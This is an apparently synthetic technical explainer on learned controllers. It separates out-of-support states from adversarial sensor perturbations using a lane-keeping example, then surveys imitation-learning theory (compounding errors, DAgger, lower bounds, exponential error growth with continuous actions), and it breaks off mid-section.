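# Out-of-distribution states and adversarial perturbations in learned controllers

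## Two meanings of "adversarial" for a learned controller

A learned controller, or policy, is a function fitted to data that maps what a machine observes to the action it takes. Engineers use such functions to steer cars, move robot arms and regulate the voltage of small power grids, often because the right rule is too complicated to write by hand. A learned controller is most reliable on inputs that resemble its training data. It can fail on an input unlike anything in that data, or on a familiar input that someone has altered slightly to cause the worst error. Researchers have called both kinds of input "adversarial". They arise differently, though, and the standard remedy for altered inputs can train the controller to take the wrong action in an unfamiliar situation, as a small example shows.

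### A car that keeps its lane

The state of a car on a straight road is the actual condition of the car and its surroundings. In this example, the state is simplified to one number, the offset x, in metres, between the car and the centre of the lane. The observation is the sensor data about that state, such as a camera image or an estimate of x. Mud on the camera lens changes the observation without moving the car. The observation can also contain less information than the state. Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018), in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, trained a neural network to steer a simulated rally car from a colour image of 80 by 160 pixels, while the expert controller it imitated had access to the complete state.

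Their network learned by behaviour cloning, which means supervised learning on an expert's recorded actions. The expert drives, a logger stores pairs (xᵢ, uᵢ) of input and action, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters θ of the policy π_θ until its outputs match the log:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ L(π_θ(xᵢ), uᵢ)

Here L measures the mismatch between two actions. Suppose the lane-keeping expert follows the rule u = −2x, where u is the car's sideways speed in metres per second. A real steering command controls sideways speed less directly, but the difference doesn't matter here. When the car is 0.2 m to the right of centre, the expert moves it left at 0.4 m/s. The expert keeps the car close to the centre, so the log covers only offsets within ±0.3 m.

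That sum has no term for x = 0.8, so two networks can both match the log perfectly, with identical training losses, and still give very different commands there. AIhub's *keeping learning based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (2022) says that a controller that leaves its training data may exploit the inaccuracies of its own learned component, and treats this as a separate danger from familiar physical ones, such as a legged robot falling over.

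A gust of wind could put the car at 0.8, and so could the clone's own small mistakes, since each one can move the car to a state where the clone is less accurate. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the same process, usually called compounding errors, in robots that learn by imitation.

### What counts as outside the data

The strict way to say that 0.8 is unlike the training data uses the support of a distribution. If P is the distribution that produced the training inputs, its support is the smallest closed set to which P gives probability 1. Equivalently, a point x belongs to the support when every ball around x, however small, has positive probability:

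supp(P) = {x : P(B(x, r)) > 0 for every r > 0}

If the expert's offsets can fall anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3 but nowhere else, the support is that interval. The point 0.8 lies outside it, because a ball of radius 0.4 around 0.8 has probability zero. A car at 0.8 is therefore in an out-of-support state. This definition doesn't depend on how the car got there or whether the policy makes a mistake. A network might happen to extrapolate the line u = −2x and still perform well.

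Support is all-or-nothing, so it doesn't distinguish likely inputs from extremely unlikely ones. If the expert's offsets instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the support would be the entire number line. It would include 0.8 m, even though an offset that large would occur only about once in 10¹⁵ samples and no realistic log would contain anything close to it. The looser term out-of-distribution (OOD) covers both inputs outside the support and inputs that are very improbable under the training distribution.

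A finite log is not enough to determine the support. Ten thousand recorded offsets between −0.3 and 0.3 are equally compatible with a support that is that whole interval, the interval with a small gap between two neighbouring records, the whole number line, or only the recorded points, since a finite set of points is closed, as a support must be. More data narrows the plausible options only if one also assumes something about the distribution, such as a smooth density.

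In practice, people therefore use a computable substitute. They can fit an estimate p̂ of the density and flag any input where p̂(x) falls below a threshold τ, or they can flag any input whose distance to the nearest training input exceeds a radius r. With a radius of 0.1 m, the car would trigger the second test a little beyond 0.4 m. Someone has to choose τ or r, and for camera images they also have to define distance, which is much harder than for a single offset. Whenever a paper describes an input as OOD, that label depends on a choice of this kind. *Random Expert Distillation* (2019) brought this kind of approximate support estimation into imitation learning.

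### Small changes chosen to do harm

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, limited in size or area, that someone selects so that the policy errs as badly as possible. The size limit is usually ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where δ is the change and ε is its maximum size. An area limit allows large changes within a small region, such as a printed patch in the camera's view.

Adversarial training is the standard defence. (The term has other meanings, of which more below; here it means training on worst-case perturbed copies of the training inputs.) *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) put the idea in the form that most later work has followed:

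min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(π_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The expectation is over training pairs of an input x and its correct output y. The inner maximisation represents the attacker by finding, for each training input, the allowed change that produces the largest error. The outer minimisation adjusts the network to reduce that error. In practice, training alternates between the two steps and approximates the exact maximum with a few steps of gradient ascent.

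Two features of the formula matter for controllers: it covers only balls of radius ε around training inputs, and it treats y, the right answer at x, as the right answer at x + δ too. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) builds its theoretical model of adversarial training on this property, requiring a classifier to give every point in a ball the label of the ball's centre.

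Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also considered data that lie on a manifold, a thin, curved surface of dimension k inside an input space of much higher dimension d. Robustness to perturbations of size ε requires the right answer everywhere within ε of that surface. They proved that when d − k is large, the balls around a realistic number of samples fill a vanishing share of this region. For two flat parallel sheets, ball-based training needs more samples than a plain nearest-neighbour classifier to be equally robust, by a factor that grows at least as fast as 2 to the power k/2. These are worst-case results about classifiers. But the region that the balls fail to fill is itself only a thin layer around the data, and a car half a metre outside its logged range may be well beyond that layer.

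Reusing the label makes sense when the perturbation affects only the sensors. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) analyses this setting for controllers that learn from reward. The adversary replaces the observation of a state s with another state from an allowed set B(s), typically the readings within sensor error, but the environment still evolves from the true s. In the paper's example, a car's GPS reading is slightly off, so a route that looks safe from the reported position runs into a wall from the real one.

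In this setting, Zhang and colleagues showed that an optimal adversary can reduce a policy's expected reward by at most a constant times the largest total variation distance (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the policy's action distributions at s and at any reading in B(s). A policy that acts almost the same across B(s) therefore loses little. This is a good argument for requiring the same action at nearby readings, but it holds only if the perturbation leaves the true state unchanged.

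### One reading, two right commands

Suppose adversarial training on the car's lane-keeping log uses a large radius of 0.5 m. The ball around the training input 0.3 then stretches from −0.2 to 0.8, and every point in it is labelled with the expert's action at the centre, −0.6. The network therefore learns to output a command of −0.6 at an offset of 0.8, where the expert's rule gives −1.6.

In calm air, the weaker command from adversarial training takes about 0.83 seconds to bring the car from 0.8 m back to 0.3 m, while the expert would take 0.49 seconds. If a crosswind pushes the car outward at 1 m/s, the expert's rule still moves it inward from 0.8 m at 0.6 m/s. Under the weaker command, the car moves outward at 0.4 m/s and leaves the lane.

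Shrinking the radius does not help. The expert's action changes by 2 units per metre, so the reused label at a distance δ from its centre is wrong by 2|δ|, and by 2ε at the edge of the ball. With ε = 0.05 the largest error is a harmless 0.1, but the balls end at 0.35, so the training data do not cover 0.8. With ε = 0.5 the balls reach 0.8, but the error there is 1.0. No radius both covers the unfamiliar state and gives it the right label, unless the right action is constant.

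Large balls also overlap and give the same input conflicting labels. The input x = 0 lies in the ball around 0.3, whose label is −0.6, and in the ball around −0.3, whose label is +0.6. A single network cannot output both, so training produces a compromise, which is a flatter, more sluggish response in ordinary driving. This fits with the trade-off that *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) describes for adversarial training generally, in which resilience to norm-bounded perturbations comes with a drop in nominal performance.

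The label −0.6 is correct if the car is at 0.3 and someone has tampered with the sensor so that it reads 0.8. In that case, −1.6 would send the car across the lane. But if the car has actually moved to 0.8, −1.6 is the correct command. A policy that receives only the current reading cannot distinguish these cases, no matter how it is trained. It would need more information, such as the recent history of readings or a second sensor. Adversarial training assumes that only the reading changed, which is false for an out-of-support state because the car itself has moved.

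Remedies for out-of-support states therefore try to supply a new action or return the system to states the training data covers. *Out-of-Distribution Recovery with Object-Centric Keypoint Inverse Policy for Visuomotor Imitation Learning* (2024) adds a recovery policy to a cloned one. The recovery policy returns the task's objects to configurations that resemble the training data, and the cloned policy can then continue. In *RESample*, Xue, Lu and colleagues (2025) change the data instead. They point out that robot demonstration sets contain only successful runs, with no examples of failure or recovery, and they generate additional OOD samples automatically. For the lane-keeping car, either approach must find that the correct action at 0.8 is −1.6.

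Adversarial training can also avoid reusing labels. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) starts from a mathematical condition that a controller must satisfy at every state in a region for its performance guarantee to hold. A gradient search looks through the region for states and disturbances that violate the condition, and training penalises the controller for each violation. A further term expands the certified region until it stops growing. The search is adversarial in the ordinary sense, but the method evaluates the condition separately at each state, so the error in the lane-keeping example does not arise. This requires a condition that can be evaluated at any state, which a log of demonstrations does not provide.

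### Whether it is outside, and whether anyone chose it

Much of the confusion disappears if we ask separately whether an input lies outside the support and whether someone chose it to cause trouble. The answers are independent, and the lane-keeping car can illustrate all four combinations.

| | Nobody chose it | Someone chose it |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the support** | The car sits at 0.1 m during ordinary driving. | A tester searches the offsets within ±0.3 m for the one where the clone's command is worst, and starts the car there. |
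| **Outside the support** | A gust carries the car to 0.8 m. | A saboteur interferes with the steering until the car is at 0.8 m. |

In both entries in the bottom row, the clone computes the same command at 0.8 and needs the same correction, whether a gust or a saboteur is responsible. The cases differ in how often the problem occurs. Gusts that strong may be rare enough to tolerate, but a saboteur can cause the worst available state every time. Average failure rates are therefore much less informative about sabotage than about wind.

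People tend to overlook the combination of "inside" and "chosen" because they often assume that an adversary must do something exotic. A clone can fit the log well on average and still do poorly at particular offsets in the middle of the range, and an adversary only has to find one of them. A 2019 paper by Stutz and colleagues, reviewed in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), holds that adversarial examples on the data manifold are generalisation errors, the ordinary mistakes of an imperfect fit. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) studies a similar case. It takes familiar states from expert demonstrations and computes how much a small, worst-case disturbance to the action could reduce the chance of success from each one. The adversary picks the disturbance, and a state counts as critical if a small disturbance can turn a likely success into a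 likely failure.

Real attacks can also move from one entry to another as they unfold. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) studies robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. An optimised patch in the image corrupts the robot's actions, and those actions push the robot or nearby objects into different physical configurations. Removing the patch makes the observations clean again, but the robot must continue from the state it has reached. The attack on the observation has become a problem with the state. That state may well be outside the support, but the fact that an adversary caused it isn't enough to determine whether it is.

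A camera image of a straight road depends on a handful of quantities, such as the car's offset, its heading and the light, but a colour image of 80 by 160 pixels contains 38,400 numbers. Realistic road images therefore occupy a very thin set in the space of all possible images, and a crafted change to the pixels will probably leave that set even if no human could spot the difference. A perturbed image may then be outside the support in the strict sense while the car's offset is an ordinary 0.1 m. The term "outside the support" therefore needs to specify whether it refers to the support of the states or of the observations.

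Researchers disagree about how often adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell stress the many directions that lead off the manifold, and show that adversarial examples can exist even when a classifier is perfect on it. They also cite Gilmer and colleagues, who concluded from an experiment on data drawn from two concentric spheres that adversarial examples occur on the manifold. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the explanations proposed by then, found insufficient evidence that adversarial examples lie off the manifold.

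Part of the disagreement may be about definitions. If every pixel carries a little normally distributed sensor noise, the support of the observations is the whole space of images, so no perturbed image is out of distribution in the strict sense of lying outside the support. That definition cannot settle whether a detector that compares inputs with the training data can pick out perturbed images, which is the more useful empirical question.

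### How papers use "adversarial state"

The phrase "adversarial state" has no single agreed meaning. In published work, it mostly refers to perturbed states, but authors differ on what they perturb.

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) give the most explicit definition in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*. A state is adversarial if it differs from a state on a safe trajectory by at most ε in some of its coordinates, such as joint angles or velocities, and the controller ends up somewhere unsafe when it starts from there. The shift changes the robot's actual physical state. It can be unintentional, and Xiong and colleagues mention a bump in the ground and mild turbulence around a jet as examples. Their definition doesn't refer to the training distribution.

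They searched for such states deliberately, using Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the minimum of a function that takes a lot of computation to evaluate. How much the search raised the rate of safety violations, compared with random shifts, varied a lot between controllers. For one simulated running robot, with shifts of at most 0.02, random starting states led to safety violations 0.90% of the time, and the search raised this to 14.54%. For a model of an F-16's navigation controller, the figures were 0.01% and 2.60%. For some controllers the increase was small, such as from 1.71% to 1.97% for one version of a hopping robot.

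Their defence combines a detector for dangerous states with an auxiliary policy that takes over and proposes a different action. One would expect this approach because the state has physically changed, and it is closer to the remedies for out-of-support states than to adversarial training.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) also use "adversarial" to mean a perturbed state in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*. They let a neural network control the voltage from solar panels in a small power grid. A switching rule hands control to a simpler, provably safe controller whenever the network outputs a dangerous action. To test the rule, they start with a normal state and nudge it in a direction that should lower the network's estimate of future reward. The attack succeeds if the network's action at the nudged state triggers the switch. The highest success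 rate they observed was 0.008%.

In a section on generalisation in the same paper, Damare and colleagues also test unfamiliar states by starting the grid from initial values outside the training range. They rightly keep this experiment separate from the adversarial one. In the two simpler grid configurations, the voltage reached its target in all 100 runs, though it took longer, averaging 108.7 milliseconds in the simplest configuration against 67.5 in the ordinary test. So an input outside the training range need not cause a failure, at least for a smooth, low-dimensional system like this one.

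For Zhang and colleagues, whose adversary tampers only with readings, an "adversarial state" is a false observation, and the right action is still the one for the original state. They report that naively adding such states to the stored experience from which a controller learns made training unstable in most environments, or did little for robustness against strong attacks. Xiong and colleagues also perturb a state and use nearly the same words, but in their case the right action is the one for the new state. Someone who borrows a defence from one of these papers to solve the problem in the other will get the lane-keeping error.

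*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* also extends the term to changes whose norm is not limited to a small ε. Its attack uses a generative image model to produce observations whose meaning differs from the truth. The altered observations remain realistic and consistent with the preceding ones so that they are hard to detect.

The support-based sense, in which an adversarial state is any state outside the support of the training data, seems to have no established published definition. The nearest use is in Lee and colleagues' work on the rally car. In one step of their algorithm, the learned policy acts "until an adversarial input occurs", and the surrounding text makes fairly clear that they mean a novel input, very different from the training data. In their experiments, the novelty was a sudden change in the mass of a simulated cart, an unfamiliar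 object added to an image, or an obstacle of a kind the network had never encountered. No one had optimised any of these against the network. Once the network's uncertainty passed a threshold, control went back to the expert, which again means a different action in a different situation. "Out-of-support state" is a clumsier phrase than "adversarial state", but readers won't mistake it for an attack on the sensors.

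### The discriminator, and other uses of the word

In imitation learning, "adversarial" can also refer to a contest between two networks during training, rather than to an attacker's worst-case inputs to the finished controller. In adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, a discriminator network learns to tell the policy network's behaviour from the expert's, and the policy improves by making the two harder to distinguish. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) describes the discriminator's role as estimating the difference between the distribution of states and actions that the policy induces and the distribution in the demonstrations.

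The shared vocabulary can still mislead readers. When Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022) write in *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* that "adversarial training is often unstable", they mean training with a discriminator, but a reader from the robustness literature could easily take the remark for a finding about perturbed inputs. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) estimates the support of the expert's policy and uses the resulting score to weight the discriminator's reward. It uses "support" in the sense given above, but "adversarial" again refers to training with a discriminator.

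In *Adversarial Data Collection* (2025), the adversary is a person who disturbs the scene while a human operator demonstrates a task to the robot. The disturbances make some of the operator's attempts fail, so the recordings include recoveries as well as clean successes, and the resulting policy could try again on its own after its gripper closed on nothing. The equivalent in the lane-keeping example would be to push the car out to 0.8 m during a demonstration and record the expert's response. The log would then contain the pair (0.8, −1.6), so the data would cover 0.8 m.

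## Driving from demonstrations: how small errors lead to unfamiliar states

Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University found a way to show a neural network how to steer a van back to the centre of the road without anyone having to drive the van off-centre. His method depends on the geometry of driving, so it doesn't carry over to most other tasks. Later researchers therefore asked how much damage a policy's own small mistakes can do, and whether an expert has to correct each one.

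### Teaching a van to recover

In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1988) first trained the network, whose name stands for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, on simulated road images to turn readings from a camera and a laser range finder into a steering direction. It could follow a real road, but only under certain conditions. Pomerleau (1991) later reported in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that when the simulated roads were less curved than the test road, sharp bends confused the network. These bends were outside the training distribution, even though they are an ordinary part of driving.

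He then replaced the simulator with a human driver, who drove the Navlab, a modified Chevy van, while a computer trained the network on the current camera image and steering direction. The network was tiny by modern standards, with 960 inputs (one for each pixel of a 30 by 32 image), 5 hidden units, and 30 outputs for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

Pomerleau immediately saw that a driver who kept to the middle of the road would never show the network a situation that called for a recovery, even though the network would occasionally stray when it drove by itself. A long straight stretch caused another problem, because training on hundreds of similar images could make the network forget what it had learned about curves.

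His solution was to shift each image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 m. This gave 14 extra images in which the van appeared to be up to 1.75 m from its real position. The software moved nearby pixels further than distant ones to keep the perspective right. It also changed the steering direction for each shifted image to allow for the apparent displacement.

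ALVINN's training differs from adversarial training in that last step. If the lane-keeping car is at the centre and the software shifts the image by 0.5 m, Pomerleau's approach changes the label from 0 to −1.0, while adversarial training would keep it at 0.

To deal with the repetitive images, Pomerleau kept a store of 200 road scenes. In each cycle, 15 new images (the original and its shifted copies) replaced 15 old ones. Ten of the replaced images were those on which the network had the lowest error, and the other five were chosen at random to stop the driver's occasional steering mistakes from building up in the store. After about 50 cycles, or five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt road, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. The networks drove the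 van for up to half a mile, until the road ended or the van reached a difficult intersection. He didn't report a run without the shifted images, so it's hard to tell how much they contributed to this success.

A sideways shift doesn't change the van's heading, whereas a van that has drifted usually points the wrong way too. Rotating the images can simulate this heading error, and the correct steering again follows from geometry. But when a robot drops a cup in a kitchen, no simple image transformation can produce the resulting scene or determine what the robot should do next.

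### What one mistake can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that if training ignores this problem, the policy's total loss can grow with the square of the task's length. To see why, suppose a task has T steps and the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε per step on the states the expert visits. Suppose also, pessimistically, that the policy never recovers from its first mistake and incurs a loss of 1 at that step and every later one.

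Until the first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still among the expert's states. The probability that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε. That mistake costs T − t + 1, and adding up the possibilities gives

expected cost ≤ ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, this is 5.05. If each mistake affected only one step, the expected total would be εT = 0.1, about fifty times less. The sum is slightly too high, because the first mistake can come late only if all the earlier steps went well. If errors are independent, the exact figure is 4.89.

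Outcomes vary widely around these averages. About 90% of runs contain no mistake, and the rest lose 51 steps on average. Ten test runs would all be free of mistakes 37% of the time, so a short trial can easily make such a policy look perfect.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the theorem, which bounds the extra cost by T²ε. This is about twice the sum above because ε here is only an average over the steps. If all the errors fall on the first step, the probability of a mistake there is Tε, and that mistake adds T to the cost.

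Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which costs do grow this way. A program learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it must rely on its own previous prediction. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 mistakes.

The assumption that the policy never recovers is more reasonable for some systems than for others. The lane-keeping car halves its offset about every 0.35 seconds under the expert's rule, so a single bad command has little effect after a short time if the policy is still accurate where the car ends up. But in some continuous control problems, cloning errors can grow exponentially even though the system itself is stable.

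### Familiar states that become common, and states that are new

There is no adversary in this derivation. The policy's own commands move the car, and the car ends up wherever they lead.

A policy's induced state distribution is the distribution of states it visits when it is in control. It usually differs from the expert's, and it can differ even when the policy stays within the support of the training data. Suppose the expert spends 2% of its time between 0.25 and 0.3 m from the centre, on either side, and the clone errs on 5% of steps there and 0.1% elsewhere. Its average error on the expert's states is about 0.2%. If the clone wanders more and spends 20% of its time in those outer strips, its error rises to about 1.1%, although the car has never been anywhere the expert didn't go.

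If the policy visits every state at most C times as often as the expert does, its error rate on the states it visits is at most Cε, so it makes at most CTε mistakes per run on average. With C = 10 and the earlier values of T and ε, this bound is one mistake per run. The bound does not apply if the policy spends time in states the expert never visits, such as at 0.8 m, because no finite C exists.

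The two situations also require different data, because more demonstrations can fix errors in states that the expert rarely visits but can't supply the right action for a state that the expert never visits.

### DAgger: the learner drives and the expert labels

Ross and Bagnell proposed two algorithms that gradually hand control from the expert to the learner. One trains a separate policy for each step of the task, which is impractical when T is large. The other, SMILe, produces a random mixture of policies, some of them worse than others. Ross and colleagues wanted a single deterministic policy instead, and their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

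1. The expert performs the task, and the first policy learns from the recorded states and actions.
2. The current policy performs the task, and a program records the states it visits.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action it would have taken there.
4. The program adds the new pairs to all the earlier data.
5. A new policy learns from the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.

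If the lane-keeping clone drifts to 0.4 m in the second step, the expert labels that state −0.8, and the next policy trains on an example of how to return from there. The expert can also take over some of the actions in early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with states that a better one would never visit. After N rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

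The guarantee depends on how quickly the expert could repair a mistake. Let c be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Let ε_N be the average error of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, on the states from all N rounds. If N is at least of order cT, up to logarithmic factors, then some policy in the sequence satisfies

extra cost ≤ cTε_N + a constant that does not grow with T

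With T = 100, c = 3 and ε_N = 0.001, the first term is 0.3, compared with 10 for T²ε.

That comparison slightly favors DAgger, because ε_N and ε are measured on different states. ε_N covers the states the learners reached, which may be harder for a single policy to label correctly. If no policy in the chosen class does well on all of them, ε_N is large and the guarantee is weak. The guarantee is also weak if mistakes are irreversible, since c can then be as large as T.

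The guarantee also requires an expert who can label any state that comes up and a strongly convex loss, which deep networks generally don't have. This version also assumes unlimited data in every round. With finite data, the simplest analysis requires on the order of c²T² runs. The proof relies on online learning theory, which allows even an adversary to choose the losses, while in DAgger they come from the states that the current policy visits.

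Ross and colleagues tested the method in Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game, on a track that floats in space. The kart can fall off at any point, and the game puts it back in the centre. A human expert demonstrated the steering. The kart drove at a fixed speed, and the learner, a linear controller, updated the steering five times a second from a 25 by 19 pixel image. Each round of DAgger or SMILe added one lap of data, about 1,000 points, and both methods ran for 20 rounds.

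Plain behaviour cloning didn't improve as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. SMILe still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. The comparison covers one track and one human driver, but the difference is large.

In the second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its demonstrations didn't show what to do right up against one. The cloned policy often got stuck there, and more demonstrations didn't help. With DAgger, the policy visited those positions during training, the expert labeled them, and the policy learned to get free. The best version of DAgger covered an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long.

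DAgger helped much less in handwriting recognition, where the program's guess at each letter became part of its input for the next. The program read 83.6% of characters correctly after supervised training and 85.5% after DAgger. The image of the next letter stays the same whatever the program guessed, so a mistake changes only a small part of the input.

DAgger's main practical drawback is that the learner has to reach bad states before the expert can label them. This is harmless in a game but can be dangerous in a van, which is one reason to use monitors that call for human help.

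### When the expert's help makes no difference

DAgger's guarantee doesn't promise an improvement on every problem. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, proved that no method can promise one without further assumptions. They considered tasks with a finite set of |S| states and T steps, and a learner with N demonstrations. For any learner, there is a task on which its expected loss of reward is at least of order

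|S|T²/N

This holds even if the learner can query the expert throughout N episodes of its own. Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic, so DAgger can't do better in the worst case.

The proof uses a task in which the expert's action in any ordinary state leads to a new state at random. Any other action leads to a dead end, where the learner stays for the rest of the episode and earns nothing. Most ordinary states are rare, each occurring with probability 1/(N + 1) at any given step.

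The expert's rule can also change from step to step, so its action in a state at step 3 doesn't help predict its action in the same state at step 4. At any given step, each rare state has about a 37% chance of being absent from all N demonstrations. With 1,000 demonstrations and ten rare states, the learner has to guess on roughly 0.4% of its steps, because no demonstration shows the expert's action in that state at that step.

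Questioning the expert doesn't help, because once the learner departs from the expert's action, it is in the dead end and learns nothing more in that episode. It learns most by following the expert, which only gives it another ordinary demonstration.

The expert visits the rare states with positive probability, even when they are missing from the log. The expert never reaches the dead end, but no action there makes any difference. The quadratic loss on this task therefore comes from guessing wrong in a rare state that the expert can visit and being unable to go back, not from extrapolating poorly to an unfamiliar state.

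Ross and Bagnell's example of quadratic growth is weaker than this. It describes one policy with error ε, and Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning would solve the example perfectly after a single demonstration. They also show that a learner does better if it knows exactly how actions change the state, as it might with an accurate simulator. Their algorithm for that case reduces the loss to order |S|T^(3/2)/N when the expert is deterministic.

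### Counting whole runs instead of single steps

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about plain behaviour cloning. They use the logarithmic loss, which is −log π(a | s) when the expert takes action a in state s. Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy assigns to that action, and the loss is large when this probability is low. Summed over an episode, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy would have made all the expert's choices in those states, so minimising it fits the policy to whole runs.

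Suppose the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite class Π of candidate policies, and the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R. Then with n demonstrations, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

lost reward ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n

The bound does not include the number of steps, T. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the policy loses at most 14% of R for a task of any length. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = T and the bound grows in proportion to T, which is still much slower than T².

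The proof relies on p, the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. This probability is the same whichever of them is driving, because they pass through the same states until they first disagree. The lost reward is therefore at most pR, however badly the learner drives afterwards. Fitting whole runs keeps p to order log|Π|/n. The argument does not require a particular loss function. Foster and colleagues note that it applies to any method that estimates the distribution of the expert's runs equally well.

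This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which keeps the error per step fixed as the task gets longer, whereas Foster and colleagues keep the number of demonstrations fixed. If p stays at 0.01, the error per step is about 0.0001 for a task of 100 steps and 0.00005 for one of 200, so T²ε only doubles, from 1 to 2.

For p to stay fixed, log|Π| must not grow with T. It does not grow if the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. In Rajaraman and colleagues' setting, the policy has a separate rule for every step, so log|Π| grows in proportion to T|S|. Substituting this into Foster and colleagues' bound restores the T² factor.

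| Result | What stays fixed as T grows | Extra cost if each step can cost 1 | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Error ε on the expert's states | At most T²ε | No ability to recover |
| Ross and colleagues, for DAgger | Error ε_N on the learners' states, and c | At most cTε_N plus a constant | An expert who labels any state |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | N demonstrations and the number of states | At least of order \|S\|T²/N on the worst task | A separate rule for each step and irreversible mistakes |
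| Foster and colleagues | n demonstrations and the class Π | At most of order T·log\|Π\|/n | A deterministic expert inside Π |

DAgger's guarantee is also consistent with the lower bound. On the dead-end task, a wrong action can make the learner fail for the rest of the episode, so c is of order T and cTε_N is again quadratic in T.

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider. In both, lost reward did not increase significantly with the length of the task. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was at most 1, and gave the learner the same network architecture as the expert, so the class of policies it could learn was certain to contain the expert's. In a third task, closing brackets in the right order, performance got worse with length. Longer sequences need a more complicated expert, so the policy class has to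 grow as well.

The result is much weaker when its assumptions fail. If the expert acts partly at random and every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² even with only two candidate policies. If the policy class doesn't contain the expert, the usual per-step measure of the mismatch is multiplied by RT, which equals T² when R = T.

This kind of mismatch is common. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) gives two reasons why perfect imitation is often impossible: the learner and the expert may have different information about the state, and a robot can't always move as a human does. The rally car that Lee and colleagues trained had the first problem.

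Foster and colleagues also proved that in their setting no interactive method can beat the T/n rate for every class of policies, even when a single wrong action costs at most 1. They still expect interaction to help in particular problems. In one of their examples, which they call somewhat contrived, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but its second is easy. DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn to correct it with the second, while a learner with only demonstrations has to learn the first action.

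The large gap in the Super Tux Kart experiment was probably caused by a mismatch between learner and expert. The kart's controller was a weighted sum of 1,425 colour values, so it probably could not have reproduced the expert's steering exactly. The expert was a human with a joystick, who probably did not always steer the same way from the same image.

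## A stable system in which cloning errors grow exponentially

Foster and colleagues' bound depends on the probability that the learner and the expert ever disagree. That probability can be small for a game with a few buttons, but it is practically 1 for a steering wheel, because a network trained on a finite log will almost never output exactly the expert's angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, illustrate this with a small regression problem. From n exact samples of a function whose slope is at most 1, a learner can get within about 1/n of the function, but in the worst case its output still differs from the right value with probability 1. Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound also depends on exact matches, so it has the same problem.

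Simchowitz and colleagues proved that when every action is slightly wrong, small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where the effects of any disturbance die away.

### What the theorem assumes

The system moves from state x_t to x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) when the controller takes action u_t, and a task lasts H steps. The learner sees n demonstrations but doesn't know f. The system is stable in a strong sense. For any two starting states and any two sequences of actions,

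‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σₖ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖

where C is at least 1, ρ lies between 0 and 1, and k runs from 1 to t. If two copies of the system start apart or receive different actions, the resulting gap fades exponentially. The theorem assumes this with the expert in control (closed-loop stability) and also when the actions are fixed in advance (open-loop stability). The lane-keeping car doesn't even satisfy the second condition, because a car that is 0.2 m off-centre stays there if nobody steers. The systems in the theorem are more forgiving than the car.

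The expert is deterministic, and both its rule and f are smooth, with limits on their slopes and on how quickly the slopes change. The learner's policy must be "simple", meaning that it uses only the current state, its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any randomness it adds has the same distribution in every state. A smooth network trained on squared error is simple, and so is one that adds Gaussian noise of fixed size.

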